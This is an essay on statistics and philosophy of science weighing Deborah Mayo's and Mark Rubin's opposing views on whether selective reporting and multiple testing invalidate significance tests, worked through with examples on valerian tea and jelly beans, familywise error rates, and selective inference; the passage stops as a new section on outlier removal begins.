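# Does selective reporting invalidate a significance test?

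## Significance tests, selective reporting and the question in dispute

A significance test is a method for judging whether a pattern in data is larger than chance would readily produce. Researchers in medicine, psychology and many other fields use these tests to decide whether a difference, such as one between patients who took a drug and patients who took a placebo, is evidence of a real effect. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" when chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 percent of the time.

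Researchers often run more tests than they report. Someone who tries enough comparisons will eventually find one that is significant at the 5 percent level by chance, and a reader who sees only that comparison cannot tell it apart from the result of a single planned test. Many methodologists blame selective reporting for much of the replication crisis, the failure of independent teams to reproduce many published findings in psychology and some other fields.

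The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that selective reporting makes the reported 5 percent false, while the psychologist Mark Rubin holds that it does not. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the 5 percent is a percentage of.

### A test on eighteen sleepers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether valerian tea helps people sleep. Eighteen volunteers each drink the tea before bed one night and a placebo another night, in random order. The researcher counts how many slept longer on the valerian night and finds that thirteen did.

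The researcher starts by supposing that the tea does nothing, so that each volunteer was as likely to sleep longer on one night as on the other. This is the null hypothesis, H₀. The count of thirteen is the test statistic. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (2006), Mayo and the British statistician David Cox require that larger values of a test statistic mark a worse fit between the data and the null hypothesis, and that the statistic have a known probability distribution if the null hypothesis is true. The count meets both requirements, because under the null hypothesis eighteen volunteers behave like eighteen tosses of a fair coin. The researcher can therefore calculate how often each count would occur if the study were repeated many times. Nine would occur about 19 percent of the time, and eighteen about once in 262,000 studies. These possible counts and their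 frequencies make up the sampling distribution.

The p-value is the share of that distribution lying at or beyond the observed result:

p = Pr(T ≥ 13; H₀) = 12,616 / 262,144 ≈ 0.048

Here T stands for the count in a repetition of the study, and the semicolon means "computed on the assumption that". The probability covers all counts "at or beyond" the observed one because in a large enough study every exact count is improbable. With 10,000 volunteers, even the most likely result under the null hypothesis, an even split, would occur less than 1 percent of the time. A researcher who rejected the null hypothesis whenever the exact count was improbable would therefore reject it constantly. Mayo and the statistician David Hand warn in *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) that many accounts wrongly describe a result as significant when it is merely improbable under the null hypothesis.

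The p-value of 0.048 measures how surprising the data would be if the tea did nothing, not the probability that the tea does nothing. The American Statistical Association thought this confusion common enough to correct in one of the six principles on p-values it published in 2016. Another of those principles, which bears more directly on the dispute, is that proper inference requires full reporting.

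Since 0.048 falls below 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Twelve sleepers would not have been enough (p ≈ 0.12), so the researcher is in effect following the rule "reject if the count reaches thirteen". If the tea is useless, that rule goes wrong in 4.8 percent of repetitions. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and 4.8 percent is the rule's Type I error rate. (It falls a little short of 5 percent only because counts of people come in whole numbers.)

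Statisticians have never fully agreed on what p-values are for. Ronald Fisher read a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson fixed a threshold in advance to limit how often errors occur. According to *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018), textbooks often fail to separate the different frameworks for reasoning from p-values, and some researchers do not know that more than one exists. The dispute over selective reporting comes partly from that confusion, since each side can trace its view to an established tradition.

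### Which procedure is being repeated

An error rate is a frequency over a series of repetitions. Mayo and Hand express this by assigning the error probability to the test procedure and not to the observed data. The observed result, 13 sleepers out of 18, is fixed and has no error rate of its own. The 4.8 percent describes a hypothetical series of studies, all conducted in the same way, and somebody has to decide what "the same way" includes.

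Even an honest study can raise this question. Suppose the researcher did not know whether valerian lengthens or shortens sleep and would have reported a finding in either direction. A count of five or fewer would then also have led to a rejection, so the rate of false rejections doubles to about 9.6 percent, although the observed count is still thirteen. Statisticians routinely make this adjustment by using a two-sided test. Mayo and Cox describe the doubling as an allowance for selection, because the researcher in effect runs one test in each direction and keeps the better result.

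Now suppose that the researcher also tried chamomile tea on eighteen other volunteers. Ten of them slept longer, which is nowhere near significant, and the researcher leaves chamomile out of the article. Two error rates are on offer. Over repetitions of the valerian study alone, a useless tea would pass 4.8 percent of the time. This is the nominal error rate, the rate for the reported test taken by itself. Over repetitions of the whole enterprise, in which the researcher tries both teas and reports whichever one passes, two useless teas would yield at least one false rejection at a rate of

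1 − (1 − 0.048)² ≈ 0.094

This second figure is the familywise error rate of the two tests. Mayo calls it the actual error rate because it covers everything the researcher did. It rises with the number of tests, to about 64 percent for twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level. Calling it "actual" already favors one side of the dispute. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, keeps the word in quotation marks throughout because, in Rubin's view, the error rate relevant to an inference is always hypothetical.

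Leaving out the chamomile result because it was disappointing is selective reporting. It becomes p-hacking when the researcher runs several tests and reports the significant ones without disclosing the others or correcting for them. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so each tea would need a p-value of 0.025 or less. Other common forms of p-hacking, listed by Rubin, include dropping inconvenient participants, adding control variables, switching to a different outcome, and checking the data repeatedly while collecting more.

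Selective reporting differs from exploratory analysis, which is analysis the researcher did not plan before seeing the data. A researcher who notices that valerian seems to work mainly for the older volunteers, and then tests that idea on the same eighteen people, is exploring, and may report every step. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. The line between exploratory and confirmatory analysis is less firm than most researchers assume. *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* (2024), a blog post critical of current reforms, notes that the distinction appears to have no formal definition in either statistical theory or the philosophy of science. Mayo and Rubin disagree about, among other things, whether p-values keep their meaning in exploratory work.

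### From predesignation to preregistration

The worry is older than the modern significance test. The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) held that sound induction from a sample has two rules, which he thought people broke very often. The sample must be random, and the investigator must decide which property to look for before examining it, a rule he called predesignation. Peirce argued that a sufficiently ingenious person can always find some obscure feature shared by every member of a sample, even if nothing else in the whole class has it. He compared this to geometry, where one can draw a curve through any series of points. The investigator therefore learns nothing about the class by finding such a feature. Mayo (1996) quotes this argument at the head of her chapter *Hunting and Snooping*.

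Peirce allowed exceptions to the rule. He thought that failing to predesignate is no great fault when the sample is very large and the shared feature is striking, because the limits of human imagination and experience already narrow the field of candidates. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsification the mark of science, required scientists to state beforehand which outcomes would count against a hypothesis. Mayo and Cox report that he later dropped this requirement.

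The statistician Egon Pearson called choosing a test after inspecting the observations "a dangerous practice", because almost any sample will contain something exceptional even when only chance is operating. The social scientist Hanan Selvin gave the point its modern form in 1958 by distinguishing the "computed" level of significance, which a researcher gets by treating the chosen comparison as the only one, from the "actual" level, which takes the choosing into account. Mayo took her terms from him.

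Preregistration is the modern descendant of Peirce's rule. Researchers post a public, time-stamped plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. Medical trials adopted it first, and some of the social sciences have followed. Mayo welcomes this change in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), but she has never held that researchers must plan everything. In a 1996 chapter, she describes strict predesignation as folklore about the Neyman–Pearson theory and points out that statisticians properly use the same data both to suspect and to check a violation of a test's assumptions. She condemns reporting a result found by searching as if it had been the only one planned. But she does not object to searching for ideas, and she notes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Preregistration* (2024) that testing a pattern on new data does not count as dredging,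 however the researcher found the pattern.

### The two positions

Mayo and Cox trace the disagreement to an old dispute about what evidence is, and in particular whether choosing a hypothesis because it fits, or clashes with, the data in hand changes how strongly those data bear on it. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought it does not, because they saw support as a logical relation between the hypothesis and the data, which does not depend on the order in which a person thought of them. William Whewell, the Victorian historian and philosopher of science, and Peirce thought it does. Mayo and Cox accept that earlier choices are irrelevant to a p-value if it is only a mathematical relation between data and a probability model, but they add that a p-value understood in that way no longer serves its purpose in frequentist statistics.

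Mayo calls her position error statistics. On this view, data are evidence for a claim only if the procedure that produced them would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A test is more severe when it is more likely to expose a false claim. A researcher who tries two teas and reports the winner is using a procedure with two chances of mistaking luck for an effect, and the reported error rate has to cover both. Mayo admits that calling this the actual procedure favors one description of it. She replies that the test is meant to rule out chance as the explanation, and that nobody can judge whether it has done so while ignoring the search. Cox, Hand and the economist Aris Spanos have argued alongside her, and the psychologist Daniël Lakens based his case for preregistration in *The value of preregistration for psychological science* (2019) on her philosophy.

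Rubin, who calls his position the formal inference approach, argues that the relevant error rate is determined by the inference the researcher formally reports. An article that reports thirteen valerian sleepers out of eighteen and rejects the valerian null hypothesis makes one decision about one hypothesis, which Rubin terms an individual inference. The Type I error rate for that decision is 4.8 percent, whatever anyone did with chamomile. The 9.4 percent belongs to a different hypothesis, the joint null hypothesis that neither tea works. The article draws no conclusion about that hypothesis, and could not do so without revealing the chamomile study. For Rubin, how the researcher arrived at the valerian test is irrelevant, just as the origin of a scientific theory is, for Popper, irrelevant to its validity. Rubin sees the approach as implicit in Fisher, who wrote that the populations to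 which a significance test refers exist only in the statistician's imagination. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, extended the argument to other practices, and Rubin (2025) argued that worries about inflated error rates have a place in Mayo's philosophy but not in an approach centered, like Popper's, on testing theories. He does not deny that p-hacking exists or that it is a form of bias.

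The dispute is among people who care about error rates. Many Bayesians, who use probability to measure how far data support a hypothesis, regard a procedure's error rates as irrelevant once the data have been collected, so the question hardly arises for them.

The two sides come closest on motive. Mayo accepts that a researcher may choose a test out of hope, or for financial reasons, without spoiling its error probabilities. Rubin wants to extend this to a test that the researcher chose because of its result. Mayo and Cox refuse, because letting the result influence the choice changes the procedure that produces the p-value. In the tea example, an enthusiast who cares only for valerian would report on valerian in every repetition, while a researcher who reports the winner would sometimes report on chamomile instead. Nobody disputes that these are different patterns of behavior. The open question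 is whether the difference matters to a reader who wants to know about valerian, and I think neither side can settle it by calculation. Synthese's call for papers *Severity and Learning from Error*, with a deadline of 15 December 2026, still describes how to understand severe testing as an unsolved problem.

### Three things "invalid" can mean

Critics who call a selectively reported test invalid may be making any of three complaints, and much of the argument is confused because they do not say which.

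One objection, made by Selvin, is that the reported probability is wrong, because the article gives 0.048 when the true figure is 0.094. Whether he was right depends on what the number is supposed to describe. It is correct as the probability that eighteen drinkers of a useless valerian tea would have thirteen or more long nights, but it is about half the probability that a researcher working in this way would have a false discovery to announce.

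A reader might also accept that 0.048 is the correct rate for the valerian test but doubt that the result is much evidence against luck, given that the researcher had other chances to get one like it. Someone who tests many useless teas and reports only successes will nearly always have one to report. This is Mayo and Cox's main objection. They write that they are less concerned with a long series of false announcements than with how poorly the search separates genuine effects from chance ones in the case at hand. Rubin answers that how well the researcher has tested the valerian hypothesis depends only on the valerian test.

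The remaining complaint concerns the substantive claim, the statement about the world that the researcher wants to support. In the example, this claim is "Valerian improves sleep", while the null hypothesis is a statistical one about the chance that a volunteer in the study sleeps longer on a given night. The substantive claim can be false even when the statistical conclusion is right. For example, volunteers might recognize the taste of the tea and sleep better because they expect to. Both sides agree that error rates do not cover mistakes of that kind. Mayo and Hand call it "particularly pernicious" to infer a research claim from a single significant result.

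Selective reporting can bias a substantive claim even if every reported probability is correct, and Rubin accepts this under two conditions. The missing results must be relevant to the claim, and they must be evidence that an effect is absent, not just a failure to find one. The chamomile result has little bearing on the claim that valerian works, but it clearly bears on the claim that herbal teas improve sleep, though perhaps less than it seems. If chamomile helped people sleep longer 70 percent of the time, a study of eighteen volunteers would still miss the threshold of thirteen almost half the time, so a result of ten out of eighteen is weak evidence that chamomile does nothing.

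All three complaints can be put to each of the cases that follow, and they often get different answers.

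## Twenty comparisons with one reported

Hanan Selvin illustrated the difference between the "computed" and "actual" levels of significance with a researcher who examines twenty sets of differences, tests the one that looks large enough, and finds it significant at the 5 percent level. Because the researcher had picked that result out of twenty, Selvin put the actual level, the probability that chance alone would produce such a result, at 64 percent.

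A 2011 cartoon by Randall Munroe retells the story with jelly beans. Scientists look for a link between jelly beans and acne and find none. They then test twenty colors one at a time and get a significant result for green, and a newspaper announces that green jelly beans are linked to acne. In Rubin's version, volunteers who ate green jelly beans had more acne than a control group, with p = 0.009. The researcher does not report the other nineteen colors, which all gave p-values above 0.05.

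### Where the 64 percent comes from

For each color, the null hypothesis is that jelly beans of that color have no effect on acne. If that is true, the test leaves it standing 95 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, these probabilities multiply. Two true null hypotheses both survive with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and all twenty survive with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In the remaining cases, at least one of them falls:

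Pr(at least one rejection; all twenty null hypotheses true) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This is the familywise error rate of the search. On average, such a search turns up one false positive (20 × 0.05).

The tests would be independent if the scientists recruited new volunteers and a new control group for each color, but not if they compared every color with the same control group. If that control group happened to have unusually clear skin, all twenty colors would look harmful. False rejections would therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one would be below 64 percent. If the tests always agreed, it would be 5 percent. Mayo and Rubin both treat the formula as a worst case for tests related in this way. In her blog post *capitalizing on chance (ii)*, Mayo calls Selvin's assumption of independence unrealistic, but adds that without it there may be no clear way to calculate the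 actual level even approximately.

The 64 percent applies to a threshold of 0.05, and green's p-value of 0.009 was well below that. Mayo (2018) explains in *Tour III Auditing* that one adjusts a particular p-value by calculating how often the smallest of the twenty would be at least as small as the one observed. For green this is 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 0.17, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, gives the same verdict, because 0.009 is above 0.05/20 = 0.0025. So on Mayo's view the green result is much weaker than it looks, but not nearly as weak as "64 percent" suggests.

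Selvin also calculated that a search through twenty true null hypotheses would yield at least two significant results about 26 percent of the time, at least three between 7 and 8 percent, and at least four between 1 and 2 percent. Mayo infers that searching does not always invalidate the results, because finding enough significant ones, such as four colors instead of one, can make chance a poor explanation for the whole set.

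### Why Mayo calls the result poorly tested

Mayo's objection rests on her severity requirement. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, states it in two parts. A hypothesis H passes a severe test T with data x if:

1. x fits H, and
2. if H were false, T would very probably have yielded data that fit H less well than x does.

The first condition is easy to meet, since a vague horoscope agrees with almost anything. The horoscope fails the second condition, but Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight meets it. Astronomers checked that prediction during the eclipse of 1919, and so close a match would have been very unlikely if the prediction were wrong.

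In an ordinary significance test, H is the claim that an effect is real, and the null hypothesis is that H is false. H passes with a severity of one minus the relevant error probability. If a true null hypothesis would produce the observed difference or a larger one 3 percent of the time, H passes with severity 0.97, provided the test's assumptions roughly hold.

In Mayo's version of Selvin's case, a researcher tests twenty factors, such as high blood pressure, juvenile diabetes and multiple sclerosis, for differences between adolescents who were breast-fed as infants and those who were not. The researcher reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05 for hypothesis 13, on psychological problems, and infers that breast-fed children have fewer of these problems.

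Mayo then asks what else the study could have produced. If the researcher had chosen psychological problems beforehand, the possible outcomes would have been the p-values for that one factor. With a search, they include every factor that might have come out significant, which gives the researcher many more chances of error. If breast-feeding affects none of the twenty factors, the researcher will still announce at least one spurious difference about 64 percent of the time. The severity for hypothesis 13 is therefore about 0.36, whereas the same data would have given 0.95 in a test planned in advance.

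Mayo anticipates the complaint that she uses one definition of severity for planned hypotheses and another for hypotheses found by searching. She replies that the definition stays the same and that the two tests differ in how well they could have avoided a mistake about the same hypothesis. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober had raised a related difficulty. On what they call a rigid reading, one holds fixed the hypothesis that the search happened to pick and asks how probable such a good fit would be if that hypothesis were false. The search then makes no difference, and the answer for hypothesis 13 is 5 percent. Mayo rejects this reading because it ignores the rule the researcher used to arrive at the hypothesis.

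If hypothesis 13 is false, breast-feeding makes no difference to psychological problems, but it may still affect diabetes or blood pressure. The 64 percent figure applies only if "a fit with H" means a fit with whichever hypothesis the search selects. So the two conditions do not by themselves show that searching weakens a test. That conclusion also requires the search to be part of T, which Rubin does not accept.

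Mayo thinks selective reporting does invalidate a significance test, because a search makes an impressive result easy to get by chance. She quotes a comparison that the legal scholar David Kaye and the statistician David Freedman wrote for American judges. Ten heads in the first ten tosses of a coin are evidence that the coin is biased, but a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is not. She also uses the example of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around a cluster of bullet holes. He claims he can hit a target that somebody else has fixed, but his score does not come from that skill. Similarly, a researcher who picks out the one benefit that patients happened to show has influenced the test's result.

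Mayo judges a statistical report by how often its method would have alerted her to a mistaken claim of the same form. If it rarely would have, she denies that the report is good evidence, though she doesn't infer that the claim is false. She also puts little weight on any particular corrected p-value. On her view, a reader of the green jelly bean article who learned of the other colors could conclude that the 0.009 is misleading and that somebody should test green jelly beans again.

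### Rubin's three kinds of inference

Rubin starts from the claim the researcher reports. The same twenty tests could lead to three different claims, each with its own null hypothesis and error rate.

| Reported claim | Null hypothesis | What the researcher needs to reject it | Type I error rate, with each test at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: "green jelly beans affect acne" | Green has no effect | A significant result for green | 0.05 |
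| Union-intersection: "at least one color affects acne" | No color has an effect | A significant result for any color | 0.64 if the tests are independent |
| Intersection-union: "every color affects acne" | At least one color has no effect | Significant results for all twenty colors | At most 0.05 |

The names come from set theory. "At least one color" is a union of twenty claims, and its denial, the joint null hypothesis, is an intersection of twenty null hypotheses. For "every color", the claim is the intersection and its denial is the union.

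Rubin agrees that a researcher who claims that at least one color matters must correct the threshold, because that researcher has twenty chances to be wrong. But a researcher who claims that every color matters has only one. If that claim is false, at least one color is harmless, and the researcher will make the claim only if that color's test comes out significant, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Because the claim requires all twenty results to be significant, it is so hard to establish that, as Rubin notes, a researcher may even loosen the threshold for the separate tests.

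A drug trial shows how the first two kinds differ. Frane (2019), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, considers a treatment that would be approved if it beat a placebo on any one of five outcomes. Without a correction, a useless treatment would be approved about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Rubin's rule gives the same figure, because the decision to approve rests on five tests. If the treatment had to succeed on all five outcomes, the regulator would need no correction, and the two sides agree on cases like these.

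They disagree about the newspaper's claim, which is only about green jelly beans. Rubin says the claim rests on one test, so its error rate is 0.05. He argues that applying the 0.64 to it commits the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a group is true of each member. A group of twenty people will probably include a left-hander, but any given member is probably right-handed. Likewise, when no color has an effect, at least one of the twenty tests will probably be significant, but the test of green jelly beans still has only a 5 percent chance of being significant. Rubin compares talk of "inflation" to saying that somebody's height has been inflated because a friend is taller.

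When a researcher makes twenty separate decisions about twenty hypotheses, the 0.64 is the chance of at least one mistake among them. Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that this isn't a Type I error rate, because it doesn't measure the false rejection of any one hypothesis. In a genetic study with a huge number of tests, at least one mistake is almost certain, but the error rate for each test stays at 0.05.

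Rubin compares reporting one of twenty comparisons to doping control in which officials test twenty athletes for illicit drugs, find one positive result, and announce only that one. He points out that searching through twenty athletes does not change the test's ability to avoid an error about the one who tested positive. This seems right, since a laboratory is no more likely to misjudge a clean sample because it has nineteen others to test.

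But the example also shows what bothers Mayo. If the test wrongly flags 5 percent of clean athletes, officials who test twenty clean athletes will flag at least one about 64 percent of the time. The public hears only the accusation, which would sound the same whether or not anybody had cheated. A lawyer for the accused would want to know how many athletes the officials had tested, and would ask them to analyze a second sample, even without suspecting that the laboratory had handled the first one differently from the others.

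So Rubin's charge succeeds against one reading of Selvin. If "the actual level is 64 percent" means that a test of the one selected difference would reject its true null hypothesis 64 percent of the time, the claim is false. Mayo can avoid this reading, since she says openly that she is judging one hypothesis by the overall chance of a false alarm, which she treats as a property of the method. Rubin answers that the method she describes tests the joint null hypothesis, while the hypothesis in question is the one about green.

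He says the same about the sharpshooter, who can validly calculate how often random shots would hit the painted target if he had fixed it in advance. The fraud ruins the substantive claim that he is a good shot, but not the calculation. Few newspaper readers would find much comfort in this, because they want to know whether something other than luck produced the result.

### Goeman's objection

In a review of an earlier article by Rubin, the statistician Jelle Goeman (2022) argued that Rubin had misunderstood the familywise error rate. Textbooks usually introduce it by supposing that no color causes acne and calculating the 64 percent. Goeman says that this is only an example, and that the rate is defined as the probability that a study makes at least one false claim, for any mix of true and false null hypotheses.

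He supposes that purple and teal jelly beans really do cause acne and the other eighteen colors do not. A study might then find significant results for teal and mauve, missing purple and making one false claim, about mauve. With eighteen harmless colors, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60 percent. The joint null hypothesis is false in this example, so Rubin's union-intersection claim would be correct, yet the risk of announcing a harmless color has hardly fallen. Textbooks emphasize the joint null hypothesis because the chance of a false claim is often highest when it is true.

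The Bonferroni correction works for any mixture of true and false null hypotheses. If m of the twenty null hypotheses are true, each has at most a 0.0025 chance of being rejected, so the chance of rejecting at least one of them is at most m × 0.0025. This cannot exceed 0.05, because m is at most twenty. The argument holds whichever colors have true null hypotheses, and it does not require the tests to be independent. Statisticians call this strong control of the familywise error rate, and it allows a researcher who uses the correction to name the color whose result is significant. Frane makes the same point against the physician Thomas Perneger, who had compared the correction to a doctor who orders twenty laboratory tests and learns only that some of them are abnormal. Frane answers that this would be true of a single overall test, but twenty corrected tests give a separate result for each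 hypothesis.

Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical. Under it, a researcher with uncorrected significant results for teal and mauve may claim that teal and mauve jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one color does, even though the second claim follows from the first. One would expect the more precise claim to require better evidence.

Rubin replies that Goeman confuses two ways of treating a hypothesis. In a test of the joint null hypothesis, the colors are interchangeable, and a significant result for any of them is enough to reject it. When a researcher makes a claim about teal in particular, no other color can substitute for it. Rubin holds that the familywise rate supports only the first kind of decision, so using it to support a claim about teal commits the fallacy of division again. He adds that researchers who control the error rate of each claim they report have more power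 to detect real effects, and do not need strong control over a joint hypothesis they never mention.

The charge of fallacy is weaker here than it was against Selvin. A false rejection for teal is one way a study can make at least one false rejection, so if the chance of making any false claim is at most 5 percent, the chance of a false claim about teal is at most 5 percent too. A high probability for the group, however, does not imply a high probability for each member, and a careless reading of the 64 percent makes that mistake. Rubin's complaint about power still applies. Under the correction, a harmless color has a 0.25 percent chance of being found harmful, which is twenty times stricter than the 5 percent that a claim about one color would ordinarily face.

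A defender of Rubin could also answer the puzzle about logic. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis for teal may deduce that at least one color causes acne, and that deduction rests on one test. Rubin's rule requires a correction only if the researcher would have drawn the conclusion from a significant result in any of the twenty tests. This is consistent, but it makes the error rate of the same conclusion depend on how the researcher describes reaching it, and a researcher who has hidden the other tests can always describe it as resting on one.

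Goeman does not recommend controlling the familywise rate in every case. He thinks one could have argued for leaving the twenty results uncorrected if the scientists had presented them side by side with equal emphasis. He objects to the green result because the newspaper singles it out, so if it is a false positive, it gets far more attention than the other nineteen.

### Rothman's case against adjustment

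The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made a different argument against corrections in 1990. He first objected to the joint null hypothesis, which he called the universal null. A scientist can imagine that two particular variables are unrelated, he wrote, but to imagine that chance lies behind every observation is to "suspend belief in the real world". He also thought it was no mistake to be impressed by an extreme result in "a universe brimming with interrelated phenomena". And he worried that a correction can lead a researcher to put an association down to chance and not look at it more closely.

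In *Tour III Auditing*, Mayo answers that nobody has to believe the universal null. A researcher assumes it only to work out how often a method would mislead. Nor does it imply that events lack causes. Suppose a drug appears to reduce mortality but has no apparent effect on nineteen other outcomes. Every death in the trial had a cause, but the researcher attributes to chance the fact that the group taking the drug included fewer people who were going to die. At least one of twenty outcomes is fairly likely to look better in this way even if the drug does nothing, and Mayo thinks that is enough to discredit the inference.

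Frane adds that the problem arises even when some of the null hypotheses are false, since two true ones are enough to bring the familywise rate to nearly 10 percent. Rothman later suggested that corrections make more sense for studies of psychic phenomena than for studies of medicines, where one expects real effects. Frane replies that a correction depends on how many associations a researcher examined, not on doubt about the subject.

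Rothman's worry about missed effects is more persuasive. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size at the 0.05 threshold, the chance falls to about 41 percent at 0.0025. Frane recommends a larger sample or, if researchers cannot get one, holding back the claim until a larger study confirms it. He rejects the loss of power as a reason to skip the correction, because any loosening of the threshold makes discoveries easier to claim. Many researchers accept that reason, and Frane found nine articles in which they cited Rothman and used an identical sentence to explain that they had made no adjustment because it might lead them to miss important findings.

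Frane attributes to Rubin, among others, the further objection that nobody can say which tests belong to a family. If the tests of all twenty colors belong together, perhaps every test in the scientist's career does too. Frane concedes that the choice involves judgment, but so does choosing a sample size or a threshold. A reader of the jelly bean study is interested in that study rather than the scientist's whole career. Looking at each test in isolation is also a choice, which he considers extreme.

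Rubin cites Rothman in support, but his argument does not depend on Rothman's premise. Even if a joint null hypothesis were entirely plausible, Rubin would say that its error rate is irrelevant to a researcher who makes no claim about that hypothesis.

### Error rates among the results that readers see

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for the answers to three questions about green jelly beans. Suppose no color has any effect.

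- How often would the test of green jelly beans reject its null hypothesis? It would do so 5 percent of the time.
- How often would the search produce at least one false rejection? It would do so 64 percent of the time, if the tests are independent.
- When the researcher reports on green jelly beans, how often does the report reject the true null hypothesis? It always does, because the researcher reports a color only if its result is significant.

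Rubin answers the first question and Mayo the second. The last question is closest to the position of a newspaper reader, who never sees the studies in which green came out harmless.

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, imagine scientists who each measure a quantity with a standard error of 1 and test it only if the estimate is more than 1 away from zero. If we count the hypotheses that nobody tests, the scientists falsely reject the usual 5 percent of true null hypotheses. To this extent Fithian and colleagues agree with Rubin. But the scientists test only about 32 percent of the true null hypotheses, and they falsely reject about 16 percent of those (0.05/0.32). To bring that figure back to 5 percent, they must raise the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) makes a similar point, that the ordinary test controls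 the Type I error rate overall but not among the hypotheses that somebody tests.

"Optimal Inference After Model Selection" gives the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." We can think of the data as arriving in two stages. The first stage contains just enough information to decide which question to ask, so the researcher must find something surprising in what remains. A familiar way to do this is to choose the hypothesis with one half of the data and test it on the other. Conditioning on the selection has the same purpose but wastes less of the data.

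The green result is easy to treat in this way. If a null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5 percent of them fall at or below 0.05 and 0.9 percent fall at or below 0.009. The researcher reports only the ones at or below 0.05. Among those,

Pr(p ≤ 0.009 | p ≤ 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.05 = 0.18

If green jelly beans are harmless and only results with p-values below 0.05 are reported, nearly one report in five about them will have a p-value of 0.009 or less. A p-value of 0.009 is therefore unremarkable among reported results. To reach the 5 percent level among those results, the researcher would have needed a p-value of 0.0025. The probability that green jelly beans are harmless is a different quantity, and it can't be read from an error rate.

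The Bonferroni threshold for twenty tests is also 0.0025, but only because 0.05 is one in twenty. If the scientists had tested a hundred colors, the Bonferroni threshold would have dropped to 0.0005. The conditional threshold would have stayed at 0.0025, because it depends on the rule for reporting a result, not on the number of tests.

The charge of fallacy, at least as Rubin brings it against Mayo, does not apply to this approach, because the 0.18 is a probability about green jelly beans alone. It is not an error rate for the whole family of comparisons, and it would be the same if the other nineteen colors all caused acne.

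Rubin's discussion of selective inference in his 2024 article on Type I error rates mostly concerns a different mistake. He argues that a researcher who looks at 100 correlations and tests only the largest need not correct for the other 99 unless the reported claim covers them. Similarly, someone who tests for a gender difference in ice cream preference across Europe and reports only the result for France may mislead readers about Europe, but not about France. He says an error rate does not refer to any broader population from which the researcher made the selection. The conditional rate does not refer to a broader population either. It concerns the same null hypothesis over a narrower set of repetitions, the ones in which the researcher has something to report about France.

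He can also answer that researchers may choose between a conditional and an unconditional inference, and usually make the unconditional one. In support he cites, among others, a 1958 paper by David Cox with a well-known example, in which a scientist tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and an imprecise one, and gets the imprecise one. Reporting the average accuracy of the two would be misleading, since the scientist knows which one took the measurement. Mayo accepts this too. But the coin toss doesn't depend on the measurement, whereas a search through twenty colors picks green because of the green data, so the example doesn't show that only the green test matters. Fithian and colleagues show that the ordinary and the conditional error rates agree when the choice of hypothesis is independent of the data that test it, but choosing a color because it came out significant makes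 the choice depend heavily on those data.

The conditional rate doesn't support Mayo's calculation either. Suppose that twenty laboratories each test one color, and each publishes only if its result is significant. The laboratory that publishes on green has run a single planned test, so its error rate is 5 percent both by Rubin's reckoning and by a familywise calculation for that laboratory. But its article is the same as one by a single laboratory that tested all twenty colors, and the conditional calculation gives 0.18 for both. Fithian and colleagues count this as an advantage. If every team controls its own conditional error rate at 5 percent, then in the long run the whole discipline wrongly rejects no more than 5 percent of the true null hypotheses it selects for testing, without the teams having to coordinate. Mayo comes near the same idea in a footnote to her 2008 article. She notes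 that some searches find nothing and end up in a file drawer, and that one could define a successful search as one that finds at least one significant factor, but she doesn't develop the idea.

Fithian and colleagues also give an example in which the familywise error rate is acceptable but the error rate for some readers is high. A researcher uses the data to choose a question, studying the effect of red meat on heart disease with probability 0.9 and the effect of statins otherwise. The error rate is 2 percent when the question is about red meat and 30 percent when it is about statins. The overall chance of an error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8 percent, which meets the usual 5 percent standard despite the high error rate for statins. Fithian and colleagues think that selection matters a great deal, but here they make a version of Rubin's complaint that a rate for the family need not describe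 its members.

When a study reports many selected results, a method can instead limit their average error rate. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed this in 2005 for confidence intervals, the ranges reported around estimates. Their method limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. This share is related to the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that are actually true.

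A drawback of the conditional calculation is that it treats an honest researcher and a careless one alike. Somebody who planned a single test of green jelly beans, but would not have published a null result, also gets 0.18, while somebody who would have published either way keeps the 0.009. The reader therefore has to know, or guess, whether a null result would have been published. A reader who suspects that it would not have been can divide the p-value by the 0.05 threshold. This makes little difference to a very small p-value, since 0.0001 becomes 0.002, but it greatly weakens a result just below the threshold, since 0.04 becomes 0.8.

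## An outlier removed after a null result

The jelly bean researcher had twenty questions to choose from. In the example Rubin uses to explain his position, the researcher has only one question and tests it twice on nearly the same data.

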